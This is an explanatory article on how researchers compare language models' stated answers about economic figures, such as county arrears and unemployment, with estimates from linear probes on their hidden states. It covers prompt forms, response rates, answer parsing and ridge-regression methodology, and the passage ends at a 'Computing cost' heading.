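# What language models know about economic figures and what they say when asked

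## Hidden states, stated answers and the gap between them

Large language models learn from text that includes a lot of economic data, such as census tables, company accounts and news reports on unemployment, so they will usually give a statistic when asked for one. Some of these figures are poor, but the model may still hold useful information about the case. *Revealing economic facts* (Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill, 2025) gives the example of asking for the proportion of mortgages in arrears in Orange County, California. The exact number may never have appeared in the training text, so the written answer may well be bad. But the training text did contain a great deal about Orange County and about US counties in general, and a researcher can often get a better estimate from the numbers inside the model than from its reply.

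Buckmann and two co-authors, all at the Bank of England, published the paper on 31 October 2025 in the Bank's staff working paper series, which is for research in progress. They mainly test Llama 3 8B, a model that Meta released for anyone to download. "8B" stands for 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

### From a prompt to a figure

Suppose the prompt is the unfinished sentence "The proportion of mortgages being 90 or more days delinquent in Orange County, California in 2019 was". Software first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Total Recall?* (Crane, Karra and Soto, 2025), a Federal Reserve study of what a model can recall about the US economy, gives the example of "generates", which might split into "generat" and "es". Each token becomes a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer rewrites the list, drawing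 on the lists for earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each of its hidden states is 4,096 numbers long.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that the hidden state at any position in these models depends only on the text up to that position. So the hidden state for "Orange" can't reflect the later information that the county is in California. Buckmann and colleagues take their readings from the hidden state for the final word, "was", which is the only one that can reflect the whole prompt.

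The model uses the last layer's hidden state for "was" to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply ends. When a setting called temperature is near zero, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it picks less likely tokens more often. Each reply is one draw from a distribution of possible replies. Crane and colleagues put each of their questions to Claude Sonnet 3.5 ten times and averaged the answers, because the replies varied. Even at temperature zero, only 42% of pairs of replies to the same question agreed in their first 50 characters.

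Models also write figures in pieces. Llama 3.1 8B splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, according to *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into a language model. It would write 3175000 as 317, then 500, then 0. Because 317 could also begin 317500, the first token fixes the leading digits but not the size of the number. Qwen models write one digit at a time, as *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes, and so do the versions of Gemma and Mistral in *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025). A model may not hold the whole number internally when it writes the first digit. *The Lookahead Limitation* examined the hidden states of models doing addition. Just before Gemma and Mistral wrote the first digit of a three-digit sum, the researchers could read the final digit from those states less than 24% of the time. In Llama 3, which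 writes all three digits as one token, they could read every digit well.

Only someone who runs a model can see its hidden states. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so users can run it on their own machines and save every intermediate number it computes. A company that sells access to a closed model runs it on its own servers and sends back the reply. Buckmann and colleagues knew of no leading proprietary provider that gives access to the hidden states of its generative models, so their evidence comes from open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Outsiders cannot directly check whether it holds for the strongest commercial systems.

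### Probes

A probe is a small model, usually a linear regression, that researchers train to predict a quantity from a language model's hidden states, without changing the language model. For arrears, they would collect the hidden states for counties with a recorded arrears rate, find the weights that best predict that rate from the 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, and apply the same weights to other counties. The output is a hidden-state estimate.

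The name "probe" goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In one such network, ResNet-50, a probe on the raw input misclassified 99% of images, while a probe near the end misclassified 31%. The error fell because the later layers put information already in the picture into a form that a linear formula can use. Since a layer cannot add information about the picture, a probe measures how easily a linear formula can use the information that is there.

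*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* cites a proof that no two texts produce the same set of hidden states, under conditions that the older model GPT-2 meets. Under those conditions, the hidden states always identify the county named in the text, and anyone who also had the official table could look up its arrears rate. A probe result is interesting only because a simple formula fitted without the county's own figure gets close to it. Alain and Bengio also caution against reading too much into a good score. In an untrained network with random weights, the early layers cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%.

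In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used probes to look for places and dates in Llama 2's hidden states. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places through the model, saved the hidden state of each name's last token, and fitted a linear regression to predict latitude and longitude. With the largest version of the model, the probe explained 91% of the variance in the locations of places it had not trained on. It explained 86% for places within the United States and only 36% within New York City, where most of the entries are obscure. A probe for the death years of historical figures explained 84%. Adding a question about latitude and longitude before the name made little or no difference, so the name alone was enough for the hidden state to encode the location.

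Gurnee and Tegmark cautioned that a probe can recover something the model never uses, and that it can assemble a coordinate from simpler features, such as which country a place is in. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) moved closer to economics by studying quantities like population size and birth year, and found directions in the space of hidden states along which the encoded value steadily rises or falls. Buckmann and colleagues then applied the same approach to rents, unemployment, arrears and company accounts.

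### Two gaps

An elicitation gap is a difference in accuracy between two ways of getting the same information from one model. The Bank of England paper is about the gap between hidden-state estimates and stated answers. Another kind, called a format gap here, occurs when a model answers one form of a question correctly but another form incorrectly or not at all. Researchers can measure a format gap without access to the model's hidden states.

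The format gap can be large in the best models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the article's text up to just before the fact and had it continue. In a variant, they replaced the final sentence with a question about the fact. They counted the fact as encoded if most gradable replies to either task were right. They also asked four questions without the article, two in the original direction and two from the answer back to the subject, and counted a fact as known only if the model passed all four. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without step-by-step reasoning.

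Some of that gap comes from the scoring, since passing one test out of two is easier than passing four out of four. But even on questions in the original direction alone, GPT-5 still missed about 17% of the facts it had encoded. Calderon and colleagues compared two phrasings of the same questions in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference, but the surrounding passage and the direction of the question did matter. Their facts also differ from economic statistics, because they deliberately left out anything that changes over time or that a model could guess. A county's arrears rate, for example, changes every year, and a model can make a decent guess at it.

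The two gaps may overlap. Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt might bring out knowledge that seems reachable only through a model's internals. The gap between hidden states and stated answers always depends on the prompt that produced the answers, and a clumsy prompt will make it look bigger.

### Recalled figures and generalised estimates

Llama 3 8B gives the exact population of many US counties, especially the big ones. For other county statistics, it repeats a few values for place after place. A population that matches the census to the last digit is a recalled figure, which the model saw in training and reproduces. If the model never saw a county's arrears rate, it can only give a generalised estimate, inferred from what it has learned about that county and others like it. The estimates that Buckmann and colleagues obtained from hidden states don't bunch on a few values,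 but they don't match the exact values either. They look like generalised estimates even for population, where the model can write the recalled number.

In practice, it is hard to tell whether a model is recalling a figure or estimating it. Crane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave quarterly US unemployment and consumer price inflation quite accurately back to the Second World War, which is hard to explain without recall. For GDP growth, it followed the booms and recessions but missed many of the swings between quarters. Its GDP figures also mixed the first published number with later revisions, whichever of the two the researchers requested, so a recalled figure may be one that no statistical office ever published. The same model gave values for quarters up to 2027, although its training data ended in 2024. Those values can only be forecasts, but a reader can't tell a forecast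 from a memory when the reply is just a number. Exact matches across hundreds of counties are good evidence of recall, but a single match proves little because a rounded rate can match by luck.

### What it can mean to "know" a figure

Researchers have no settled definition of what it means for a language model to know something. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, reviewed the standard philosophical accounts of knowledge and found inconsistencies and gaps in how language-model research uses the word. Empirical papers use tests in place of a definition, and different tests can give conflicting results for the same model and the same fact.

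The most familiar test is whether the model can state the figure when someone asks. This is what users care about, but it depends on the wording and on the luck of the draw. A more forgiving test is whether the model ranks right answers above wrong ones. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge for a question $q$ as the share of pairs, each made of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, in which the correct one gets the higher score:

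$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

Here $\Omega$ is the set of all such pairs and $S$ is any way of scoring an answer with the model. One choice for $S$ is the probability that the model would write the answer, which is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Another is the probability the model gives to the word "True" when we ask it whether the answer is correct. A third is the output of a probe trained on the hidden states to tell right answers from wrong ones.

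The paper's worked example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. The question is difficult because BMW makes an engine called B58. When asked to write the answer, Gemma 2 9B gives BMW a probability of 76%. Each of the two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", is compared with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs. The writing probabilities rank the correct answer higher in three pairs, the "True" method in five and the probe in all eight. Over about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe's score exceeded the best score from the model's outputs by 40% on average, though by only 14% for Llama 3 8B. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts.

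A model's output scores can also contain information that its stated answers leave out. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answers YES to every item in a yes-or-no test of validity, and so gets half of them right. Yet the margin between its scores for YES and NO, which can be measured without probing the hidden states, separates valid from invalid items at 0.887, where 1 would be perfect.

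In the loosest sense, a model knows a figure if someone can decode it from the model's hidden states, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with latitudes. The Bank of England paper uses this sense when it finds that models know more than their answers show. Anything a probe can extract then counts as the model's knowledge, including things the probe may have learned from its own training examples. The ranking test of Gekhman and colleagues is stricter in that respect, but it suits names better than numbers because it treats 1.7% and 9% as equally wrong when the true figure is 1.8%.

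### Rank correlation

For numbers, then, researchers need a measure that gives credit for coming close, or at least for getting the order right. The main one in the Bank of England paper is Spearman's rank correlation. (It ranks counties against each other. The measure in *Inside-Out* ranks candidate answers to a single question.) Sort $n$ counties by their true value and again by the estimate, and let $d_i$ be the difference between county $i$'s two positions. If there are no ties,

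$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 when the two orders agree completely, -1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose five counties have true arrears rates of 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4%, and a model gives 1.9, 1.6, 2.2, 4.8 and 3.2%. The estimates swap the first two counties and the last two. Four counties are each one place out, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$. This score is high even though every estimate is too high, and the first is nearly four times the true rate. Rank correlation shows how well a model can pick out the counties with the worst arrears, but not whether an individual estimate, such as 4.8%, is accurate.

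Stated answers often repeat, so ties are common. The usual method gives tied counties the average of the ranks they would occupy, then computes an ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks. The correlation is undefined if the model gives the same number everywhere, as happened with hospital beds in German districts, where Buckmann and colleagues entered a zero. They preferred ranks because a few extreme values remained after they cleaned the written answers and would have distorted other measures. Ordinary correlations led to the same broad conclusions. For mortgage arrears across US counties, the stated answers of Llama 3 8B have a rank correlation of 0.41 with the true figures, compared with 0.70 for the hidden-state estimates.

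## Asking for a figure in words: prompts, refusals and parsing

The stated answers behind that 0.41 come from one way of asking. A fair comparison with hidden-state estimates requires the wording that gets the best figures from the model and a sensible way to handle replies that contain no figure or several.

### Four ways to ask

Buckmann and colleagues tried four forms of prompt about US counties and US listed firms. Each form has a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text, that opens with "You are a helpful assistant". The completion prompt uses only that sentence as its system prompt. The model then receives an unfinished sentence, such as "The unemployment rate in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and continues it.

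The question-and-answer form phrases the same request as a question. Its system prompt instructs the model to give its best estimate if it does not know the answer, and to reply briefly in the form "My answer: {number}". The five-example form first gives the model five randomly chosen questions with their answers, and its system prompt instructs the model to follow their format. The chain-of-thought form also requests a best estimate, but instructs the model to think carefully first and to end with "My final answer: {number}".

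The completion prompt, the barest of the four forms, gave the most accurate stated answers on average, so Buckmann and colleagues used it for their main results. They plot the accuracy of each form but don't print the numbers, so the size of its lead is hard to state. The forms differ in several ways at once (the system prompt, the examples, the room to reason), so we can't tell from the comparison which difference mattered. A plausible reason for the lead is that a sentence ending in "was" leaves little room for anything except a number. The completion prompt also has a practical advantage, because the same text produces both the stated answer and the hidden state that the probe reads.

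They made an exception for two Qwen models, one of which reasons at length before answering, and used the question-and-answer form to prompt reasoning. That form did worse on average in the earlier comparison, so the gap for the Qwen models may be somewhat overstated.

### Replies without a number

The completion prompt got a figure practically every time, with a response rate of 1.00 for all 18 county and firm statistics. The other forms did less well, mostly on firms. These are some of the response rates:

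| Statistic | Completion | Chain of thought | Five examples | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (counties) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mortgages 90+ days delinquent (counties) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Total assets (firms) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Price-earnings ratio (firms) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Return on equity (firms) | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
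| Cost-to-revenue ratio (firms) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Debt-to-equity ratio (firms) | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

In the question-and-answer form, the model sometimes refused to give a figure for a firm, even though the system prompt asked for a best estimate. The 0.20 for mortgages is stranger, and the paper does not explain it. The arrears data leave out many counties, so perhaps some of the five examples had blank answers and the model copied the blanks. Buckmann and colleagues also dropped some firms' returns on equity and on revenue, and the five-example rates for those two are 0.82 and 0.84, compared with 0.99 for return on assets.

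Buckmann and colleagues score stated answers and hidden-state estimates on the same cases, so a firm without a stated figure drops out of both. This would do little harm if replies were missing at random, but the evidence suggests that the missing cases are the hard ones. In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked models 197,011 questions about the annual revenue of US listed companies between 1980 and 2022. They sorted the replies into three groups: within 10% of the true figure, more than 10% off, and no number. Llama 3 70B was within 10% for 54.17% of companies in 2017, but for only 6.32% in 1995.

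Company size also mattered. In their regressions for Llama 3 70B, a tenfold larger market value multiplied the odds of a correct figure by about 2.7 and the odds of a wrong one by about 1.2. Since both rise with company size, replies without a number must be more common for small companies, which the model is also less likely to get right. Leaving those replies out therefore overstates the model's accuracy.

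Scoring only the replies that contain a figure can reverse the ranking of two prompts. Suppose one prompt gets figures for 79 of 100 firms and 60 are right, a score of 76%. A second prompt gets figures for all 100 firms. It has the same 60 right, plus 3 of the other 21, for a score of 63%. The second prompt gets more correct figures but scores lower. Counting a missing reply as a failure avoids the problem, and Shah and colleagues do this in their success rate. Another option is to compare prompts only on the cases that all of them answered, although this leaves out the harder cases.

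A model can reply to almost every prompt and still give poor figures. For the number of businesses per 100,000 people, all four forms got a reply for almost every county, but the rank correlation between the completion answers and the true figures is 0.03, about what random numbers would give.

### Turning a reply into a number

The replies are text, so software has to find the figure in them. Buckmann and colleagues wrote text-matching rules for this. The rules first delete dates, because the 2019 in "in 2019" could be mistaken for the value. They then remove the separators from long numbers and convert everything to one unit, so that "$1.2 billion" and "1,200 million dollars" become the same number.

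If several numbers are left, which one is kept depends on the form of the prompt. With the question-and-answer form, models usually gave the answer first and explained it afterwards, so the rules take the first number. With the other forms, the explanation tended to come first, so they take the last. Either rule can return the wrong number. For example, if a reply reads "2.8%, down from 2.9% the year before", a strict last-number rule returns the previous year's rate. Buckmann and colleagues checked the results by hand for every variable.

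Mistakes with units can lower an ordinary correlation much more than a rank correlation. The stated market values of US firms have a rank correlation of 0.83 with the true values, but an ordinary correlation of only 0.50. For total assets, the two figures are 0.81 and 0.48. The paper does not trace the cause, but some replies that are wrong by a factor of a thousand could produce this pattern, whether the model wrote "million" for "billion" or the parsing rules misread the unit.

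Buckmann and colleagues also removed cases where the stated figure was outside the plausible range, such as an unemployment rate above 50%. Some of these may be parsing errors, which shouldn't count against the model. Others are very bad answers, and removing them makes the stated answers look better than they were. Removing these cases, like using the best prompt, probably makes the reported gap smaller.

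In the Federal Reserve study, Crane and colleagues used a second language model to read each reply and return a single number in a fixed format. Their first prompts often produced ranges or no answer, so they added instructions to always answer and never give a range. Their software still missed some answers because the second model capitalised the word "Answer" inconsistently.

### What one model recalled about the US economy

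Crane and colleagues tested one model, the June 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, without web access. They asked for quarterly values of real GDP growth, consumer price inflation, the unemployment rate and growth in industrial production. The system prompt told the model to think step by step and give its answer at the end. The main prompt asked for the value after all revisions and allowed the model to use everything it had learned, including about later events.

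The table gives the typical error in percentage points, measured by the root mean squared error. This is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more.

| Decade | GDP growth | Inflation | Unemployment rate | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 3.68 | 1.46 | 0.36 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 3.54 | 1.19 | 0.27 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 1.12 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 3.74 |
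| 2010s | 1.07 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 2.60 |

The estimates for industrial production are the least accurate, and their errors tend to go in one direction within a decade. On average, they are almost 4 points too low in the 1950s and 0.8 points too high in the 2010s. The larger early errors may reflect a lack of old text in the training data, but Crane and colleagues warn that the economy was also more volatile then, so a model that gave something like a moving average would make larger errors in those decades anyway. The same reasoning applies to differences between the columns, since unemployment moves slowly and industrial production fluctuates sharply.

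Errors also grew towards the end of the training data, which ended in April 2024. They roughly doubled over the final year for most of the series. Crane and colleagues suggest that less had been written about those months by the time training ended, since books and academic papers take time to appear.

To measure how far the model's GDP figures mixed first releases with later revisions, Crane and colleagues checked which published series best explained its answers for 1980 to 2019. When they asked for the revised figure, the best-fitting blend was 59% revised series and 41% first release. When they asked for the first release, its weight rose to 66%. The wording therefore moved the answers toward the requested series, but they still mixed the two substantially. For the 2010s, the model's typical error was 0.55 points when asked for the first release and 1.07 when asked for the revised figure.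 This may be because news reports mostly cover first releases.

In another test, the prompt requested the first release and prohibited the use of later data. The errors were still related to surprises in the following quarter's growth, but only when the regression controlled for current, past and expected growth. Crane and colleagues call this preliminary evidence of look-ahead, which is a problem for anyone who uses a model to replay past forecasts.

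They also asked the model when figures came out. For each day in a 60-week period starting in January 2014, the model had to answer as an analyst at 5pm on that day and name the latest month for which, say, inflation data were available. It did this ten times for each of 13 monthly indicators. A day counted as a problem for an indicator if more than half the replies cited data not yet published. Each indicator had problems on fewer than 7% of days, but these days differed between indicators, and on 20.2% of days at least one of the 13 had a problem.

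The opposite error, citing old data when newer data were out, was more common. In some replies the model described itself as conservative. Crane and colleagues therefore rewrote the prompt to say that both errors were equally bad, and that a 51% chance of a new release was enough to report it. Accuracy improved a lot for construction spending but fell for consumer prices, because early errors increased even though late ones almost disappeared. Rewording the prompt mostly changed the probability threshold for naming the newer month, and whether that helped depended on which error had been more common.

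It is unclear how far these results apply to other models or prompts. Crane and colleagues note that they found less accurate recall of economic series than Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) did, and suggest that the model or the prompt may explain the difference.

### The same facts in different formats

To put a number on a format gap, researchers can ask a model about the same $n$ items in formats A and B and take the difference in accuracy:

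$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i - b_i\right)$$

where $a_i$ is 1 if the model gets item $i$ right in format A and 0 otherwise, and $b_i$ is the same for format B. The items have to match. For example, Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, cite a benchmark on US counties where models scored 56.8% on narrative questions and under 15.5% on numerical ones. This is a large difference, but the two sets of questions ask for different facts, so it is not a format gap.

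Multiple-choice scores also need correcting for guessing before they are compared with scores on open answers. With four options, guessing gets a quarter of the answers right. The usual correction subtracts 0.25 from the accuracy and divides the result by 0.75, so a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), which tests whether GPT-4o can say who wrote 9,108 academic papers, corrects for a one-in-four chance before comparing the two formats.

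For economic questions, even this may not be enough. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) gave models the date of a quarter and asked whether US GDP growth had been above or below 2%. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen strong quarter would get a higher score than a randomly chosen weak one, which is 0.5 for guessing. One small model, trained only on text up to the end of 2011, reached 0.64 overall and 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onwards, which it could not have known about. Its bias towards one answer for certain dates happened to match the periods of strong growth. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore compared modern models with a set of small models trained only on earlier text, which could not know the outcome. Six of the seven modern models did better than this set. But these tests mainly show that the models can tell strong years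 from weak ones. Few years contain both strong and weak quarters, so the data can't show whether the models remember individual quarters.

There is little other economic evidence on format gaps. One example is the Bank of England comparison of four prompts. In the closest other study, *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested ten models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten kinds of quantity. These include the populations of 1,000 cities and 196 countries, although most of the others, such as the heights of buildings, have little to do with economics. They asked each model for the figures and also asked directly which of two items was larger. Then they checked how often each method put the same pairs in the right order.

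Averaged over the ten quantities, ordering pairs by the models' stated figures was much more accurate than asking the models to compare them directly. The smallest models were barely better than chance at direct comparison. Llama 3 8B gave better figures than some much larger models but did not make good use of them in comparisons. A model could in effect give city A the larger population and then pick city B as the larger city.

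The order of the names explains much of this. Lehmann and colleagues built a sample in which each misleading cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time. In that sample, the smallest Qwen model was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. Fame had a similar but weaker effect, as models tended to pick the better-known item. When the models wrote out their reasoning first, their comparisons agreed more with their own figures.

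Part of the measured gap may come from the study's design, which favors the figures. Lehmann and colleagues tried three wordings when asking for a figure and kept the answer the model was most confident in, but they scored the comparisons on all twelve prompts (six wordings, each with the names in both orders). Still, for models of this size, someone who wants to rank cities by population would probably do better to ask for each city's figure and sort the answers than to ask which city is larger.

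In other cases a change of format barely improves accuracy. Afolabi and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, 100 questions, nearly all about official population and health statistics. When the questions were about Nigeria and in English, those three models got 28–29% right, compared with 66–79% on the same questions about the US and the UK. They also asked the Nigerian questions in four languages spoken in Nigeria, and let the models answer either in that language or in English. If the models had the figure but could not express it in Yorùbá, for example, answering in English should have helped, but the average change was at most 1.9 points for any language.

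Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the models do not know these facts. That is the most natural reading, but the test rules out only one other explanation, that the models have trouble with the language of the answer. They did not try multiple choice or look at hidden states. Their grading accepts rounded versions of the correct value but marks any materially different figure wrong, so a fair estimate of Nigeria's fertility rate would get no credit. 81 of the Nigerian questions draw on one survey report, so the test covers fewer independent facts than the number of questions suggests.

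The difference between producing text and judging it has been measured more clearly outside economics. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, used pairs of sentences in 101 languages, where one sentence in each pair has a grammatical error. They checked which sentence the model assigned the higher probability, and also asked it directly which one was correct. Guessing would score 50% on both tests. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the Bank's main model, chose the correct sentence 79.19% of the time by probability but only 57.31% of the time when asked. The larger and newer Gemma 4 31B, also instruction-tuned, did better when asked, scoring 82.33% against 76.09% by probability. Judging grammar is very different from giving arrears rates, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that a format gap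 found in an 8-billion-parameter model will look the same in a stronger one.

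## Estimating a figure from the hidden states, step by step

Repeating the Bank of England procedure requires only an ordinary desktop computer, an open-weight model, a list of places or firms, and the true figure for some of them. Buckmann and colleagues used public data from 2019 on 3,142 US counties, 401 German districts, 374 UK districts and 244 EU regions, and from 2022 on 1,986 US listed firms. The models' training data extends past both years, so any of the true values could have been in it.

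### Collecting the hidden states

The first step is to write one completion prompt for each county, such as "The unemployment rate in Orange County, California in 2019 was", and run it through the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B. Without generating any text, a single pass produces a hidden state for every token at each of the 32 layers. The researcher keeps only the state for the last token at layer 25. Repeating this for all the counties gives a table with 3,142 rows and 4,096 columns, which takes up about 26 megabytes.

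The last token reflects the whole prompt and is the same word every time. County names split into different numbers of tokens, so the fifth token, for example, would be part of the county name in one prompt and part of the state in another. A single set of weights could not work for both.

Buckmann and colleagues also tried a generic prompt, "Orange County, California in 2019", which names no statistic, so its hidden state can be used to estimate all of them. It gave worse estimates than the completion prompt in all four regional datasets. For firms, the two prompts did equally well on most statistics.

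### Transforming skewed figures

Before fitting the regression, Buckmann and colleagues took logarithms of the true figures that are skewed and cannot be negative, including population, rent and total assets. US counties, for example, range from fewer than 100 residents to about 10 million. A regression minimises squared errors, so if it used the raw populations, the fit would depend mostly on Los Angeles and a few other very large counties. On a log scale, an estimate of twice the true population is as bad as an estimate of half.

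Logarithms don't exist for negative numbers, and firms make losses. For skewed figures that can be negative, such as return on equity, they used a cube root that keeps the sign:

$$f(x) = \operatorname{sgn}(x)\,|x|^{1/3}$$

Taking the cube root turns 27 into 3 and -8 into -2, which brings extreme positive and negative values closer to zero. Unemployment rates, life expectancy and arrears were not transformed.

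Anyone who wants actual figures has to reverse the transformation at the end. This doesn't change the order of the counties, so rank correlation stays the same. But reversing a logarithm gives an estimate closer to the typical value than to the average, so adding up these estimates for many counties tends to give too low a total.

### Fitting the probe

The probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in a county's hidden state $h$ by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant $b$. Because there are more weights than training counties, of which there are about 2,500, infinitely many sets of weights reproduce every training figure exactly. Most of these would do badly on a new county because they fit chance patterns in the training data.

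Ridge regression deals with this by charging for large weights. It chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i}\left(y_i - w\cdot h_i - b\right)^2 + \alpha\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is the true figure for county $i$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. The first part rewards a close fit. The second part makes the fit pay for each weight it uses, at a price $\alpha$.

If the hidden state were a single number, and both it and the true figures averaged zero, the best weight would be $\sum h_i y_i / (\sum h_i^2 + \alpha)$. With $\sum h_i y_i = 20$ and $\sum h_i^2 = 10$, the weight would be 2 with no penalty, 1 with $\alpha = 10$ and 0.2 with $\alpha = 90$. As $\alpha$ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the probe gives nearly the same estimate for every county, the average of the training figures, which is the mean baseline. A ridge estimate therefore usually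 lies between that average and the estimate from an unpenalised fit, and the estimates tend to be less spread out than the true figures.

The same solution can be written in a form that shows where an estimate comes from. For a new county with hidden state $h$,

$$\hat y(h) = \bar y + \sum_{i} c_i\,(h_i-\bar h)\cdot(h-\bar h), \qquad c = (G+\alpha I)^{-1}(y-\bar y)$$

Here $\bar y$ and $\bar h$ are the training averages, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $G$ is a table of how similar each pair of training counties is, with entries $G_{ij} = (h_i-\bar h)\cdot(h_j-\bar h)$. The estimate starts from the average and adjusts it by comparing the new county's hidden state with that of every training county. Each training county has one coefficient $c_i$, so a probe with 25 labels has 25 coefficients to find rather than 4,096. Every estimate is built from other counties' true figures, which is why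 people dispute whether the model holds the figure or the probe works it out.

The right value of $\alpha$ depends on the data, so Buckmann and colleagues tried 50 values between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{5}$, evenly spaced on a log scale. For each value, they fitted the probe on four-fifths of the training data and measured its squared error on the other fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been held out once. They kept the value with the lowest error. They used only training counties for this search. Choosing $\alpha$ with the test counties would have inflated the final score.

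They don't mention rescaling the 4,096 numbers before fitting. Someone who does rescale them should check that the best $\alpha$ isn't at either end of the range, because the effect of a given penalty depends on how large the numbers are.

### Testing on states the probe has not seen

A probe with thousands of weights can fit its training data almost perfectly, so its accuracy has to be measured on counties it wasn't trained on. The usual test is five-fold cross-validation, which splits the counties into five parts, trains the probe on four and tests it on the fifth. Each part is the test set once, so every county gets an estimate.

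A random split would make the test too easy, because counties in one state share laws, industries and house prices, and their prompts share the state's name. If the training data included 50 counties in Alabama, the probe could learn that Alabama is poor and score well on the remaining Alabama counties without any information specific to them. Buckmann and colleagues therefore put all of a state's counties in either the training set or the test set, with roughly 40 states for training and the other ten or so for testing. They did the same with German government districts, UK regions and EU countries, both in the main test and when choosing $\alpha$.

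The firms have no such grouping, so they were split at random. The probe could therefore be trained on some banks and tested on others. Banks resemble each other in ways that affect ratios such as debt to equity, so the firm test was easier than the regional one.

A score can also depend on the split, so Buckmann and colleagues repeated the whole exercise with 25 different splits and averaged the results. Rank correlations ranged only from 0.86 to 0.87 for US county population, but from 0.52 to 0.82 for unemployment in EU regions, where there are only 27 countries to divide up. These ranges show how much the choice of split matters, but they are not confidence intervals, because every repeat uses the same regions.

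### Layers, dimensions and labels

Layer 25 gave the best estimates on average across the US county and firm data. The differences between layers were small, except that layer 5, the earliest tested, did worse. Studies of other tasks also find that useful information appears from the middle layers onwards. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), a probe trained to pick the correct option began to do better than the model's own answers after the middle layers. In the smallest model in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, a probe for whether a conclusion was valid stayed close to chance up to layer 4 and reached its best level by about layer 16.

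Choosing the best layer on the same data used to report results makes those results look slightly better than they should, because the best layer's lead is partly luck. A stricter method is to choose the layer separately for each split, using only the training data. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* did this and got scores within 0.001 of those from a fixed layer. The bias is probably small for county statistics too, because the later layers differ little.

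Another option is to shrink the hidden states before fitting. Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the 4,096 numbers with a few combinations of them that vary most between counties. Buckmann and colleagues tried between 5 and 200 combinations. Llama 3 8B usually did best without PCA, but Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft, generally did better with 25 combinations. One reason PCA usually didn't help with Llama 3 8B may be that the combinations that vary most between counties are not always the ones that track, say, rent. Ridge regression also reduces the effect of combinations that vary little, but without discarding them. It multiplies the effect of each combination by $d_j^2/(d_j^2+\alpha)$, where $d_j^2$ measures how much combination $j$ varies in the training data.

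The number of labels matters most in practice. Five-fold cross-validation trains the probe on 80% of the true figures, but few people who already have the unemployment rate for 2,500 counties would need a language model to estimate the rest. Buckmann and colleagues therefore also drew small random training sets, still keeping training and test states apart, and averaged over 30 to 300 draws for each size. With only 25 labels, the rank correlation was already 0.05 higher for the hidden-state estimates than for the stated answers, on average across all five datasets, and the probe did better for most statistics. Its accuracy often levelled off after a fairly small number of labels. PCA with two combinations helped for some statistics when the training set was very small.

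The lead of 0.05 is modest and is an average over many draws. A single set of 25 labels could give noticeably better or worse results, partly because $\alpha$ then has to be chosen by fitting to about 20 counties and testing on five. The stated answers use no labels, so some of the probe's lead may come from the labels rather than the model.

### Computing cost

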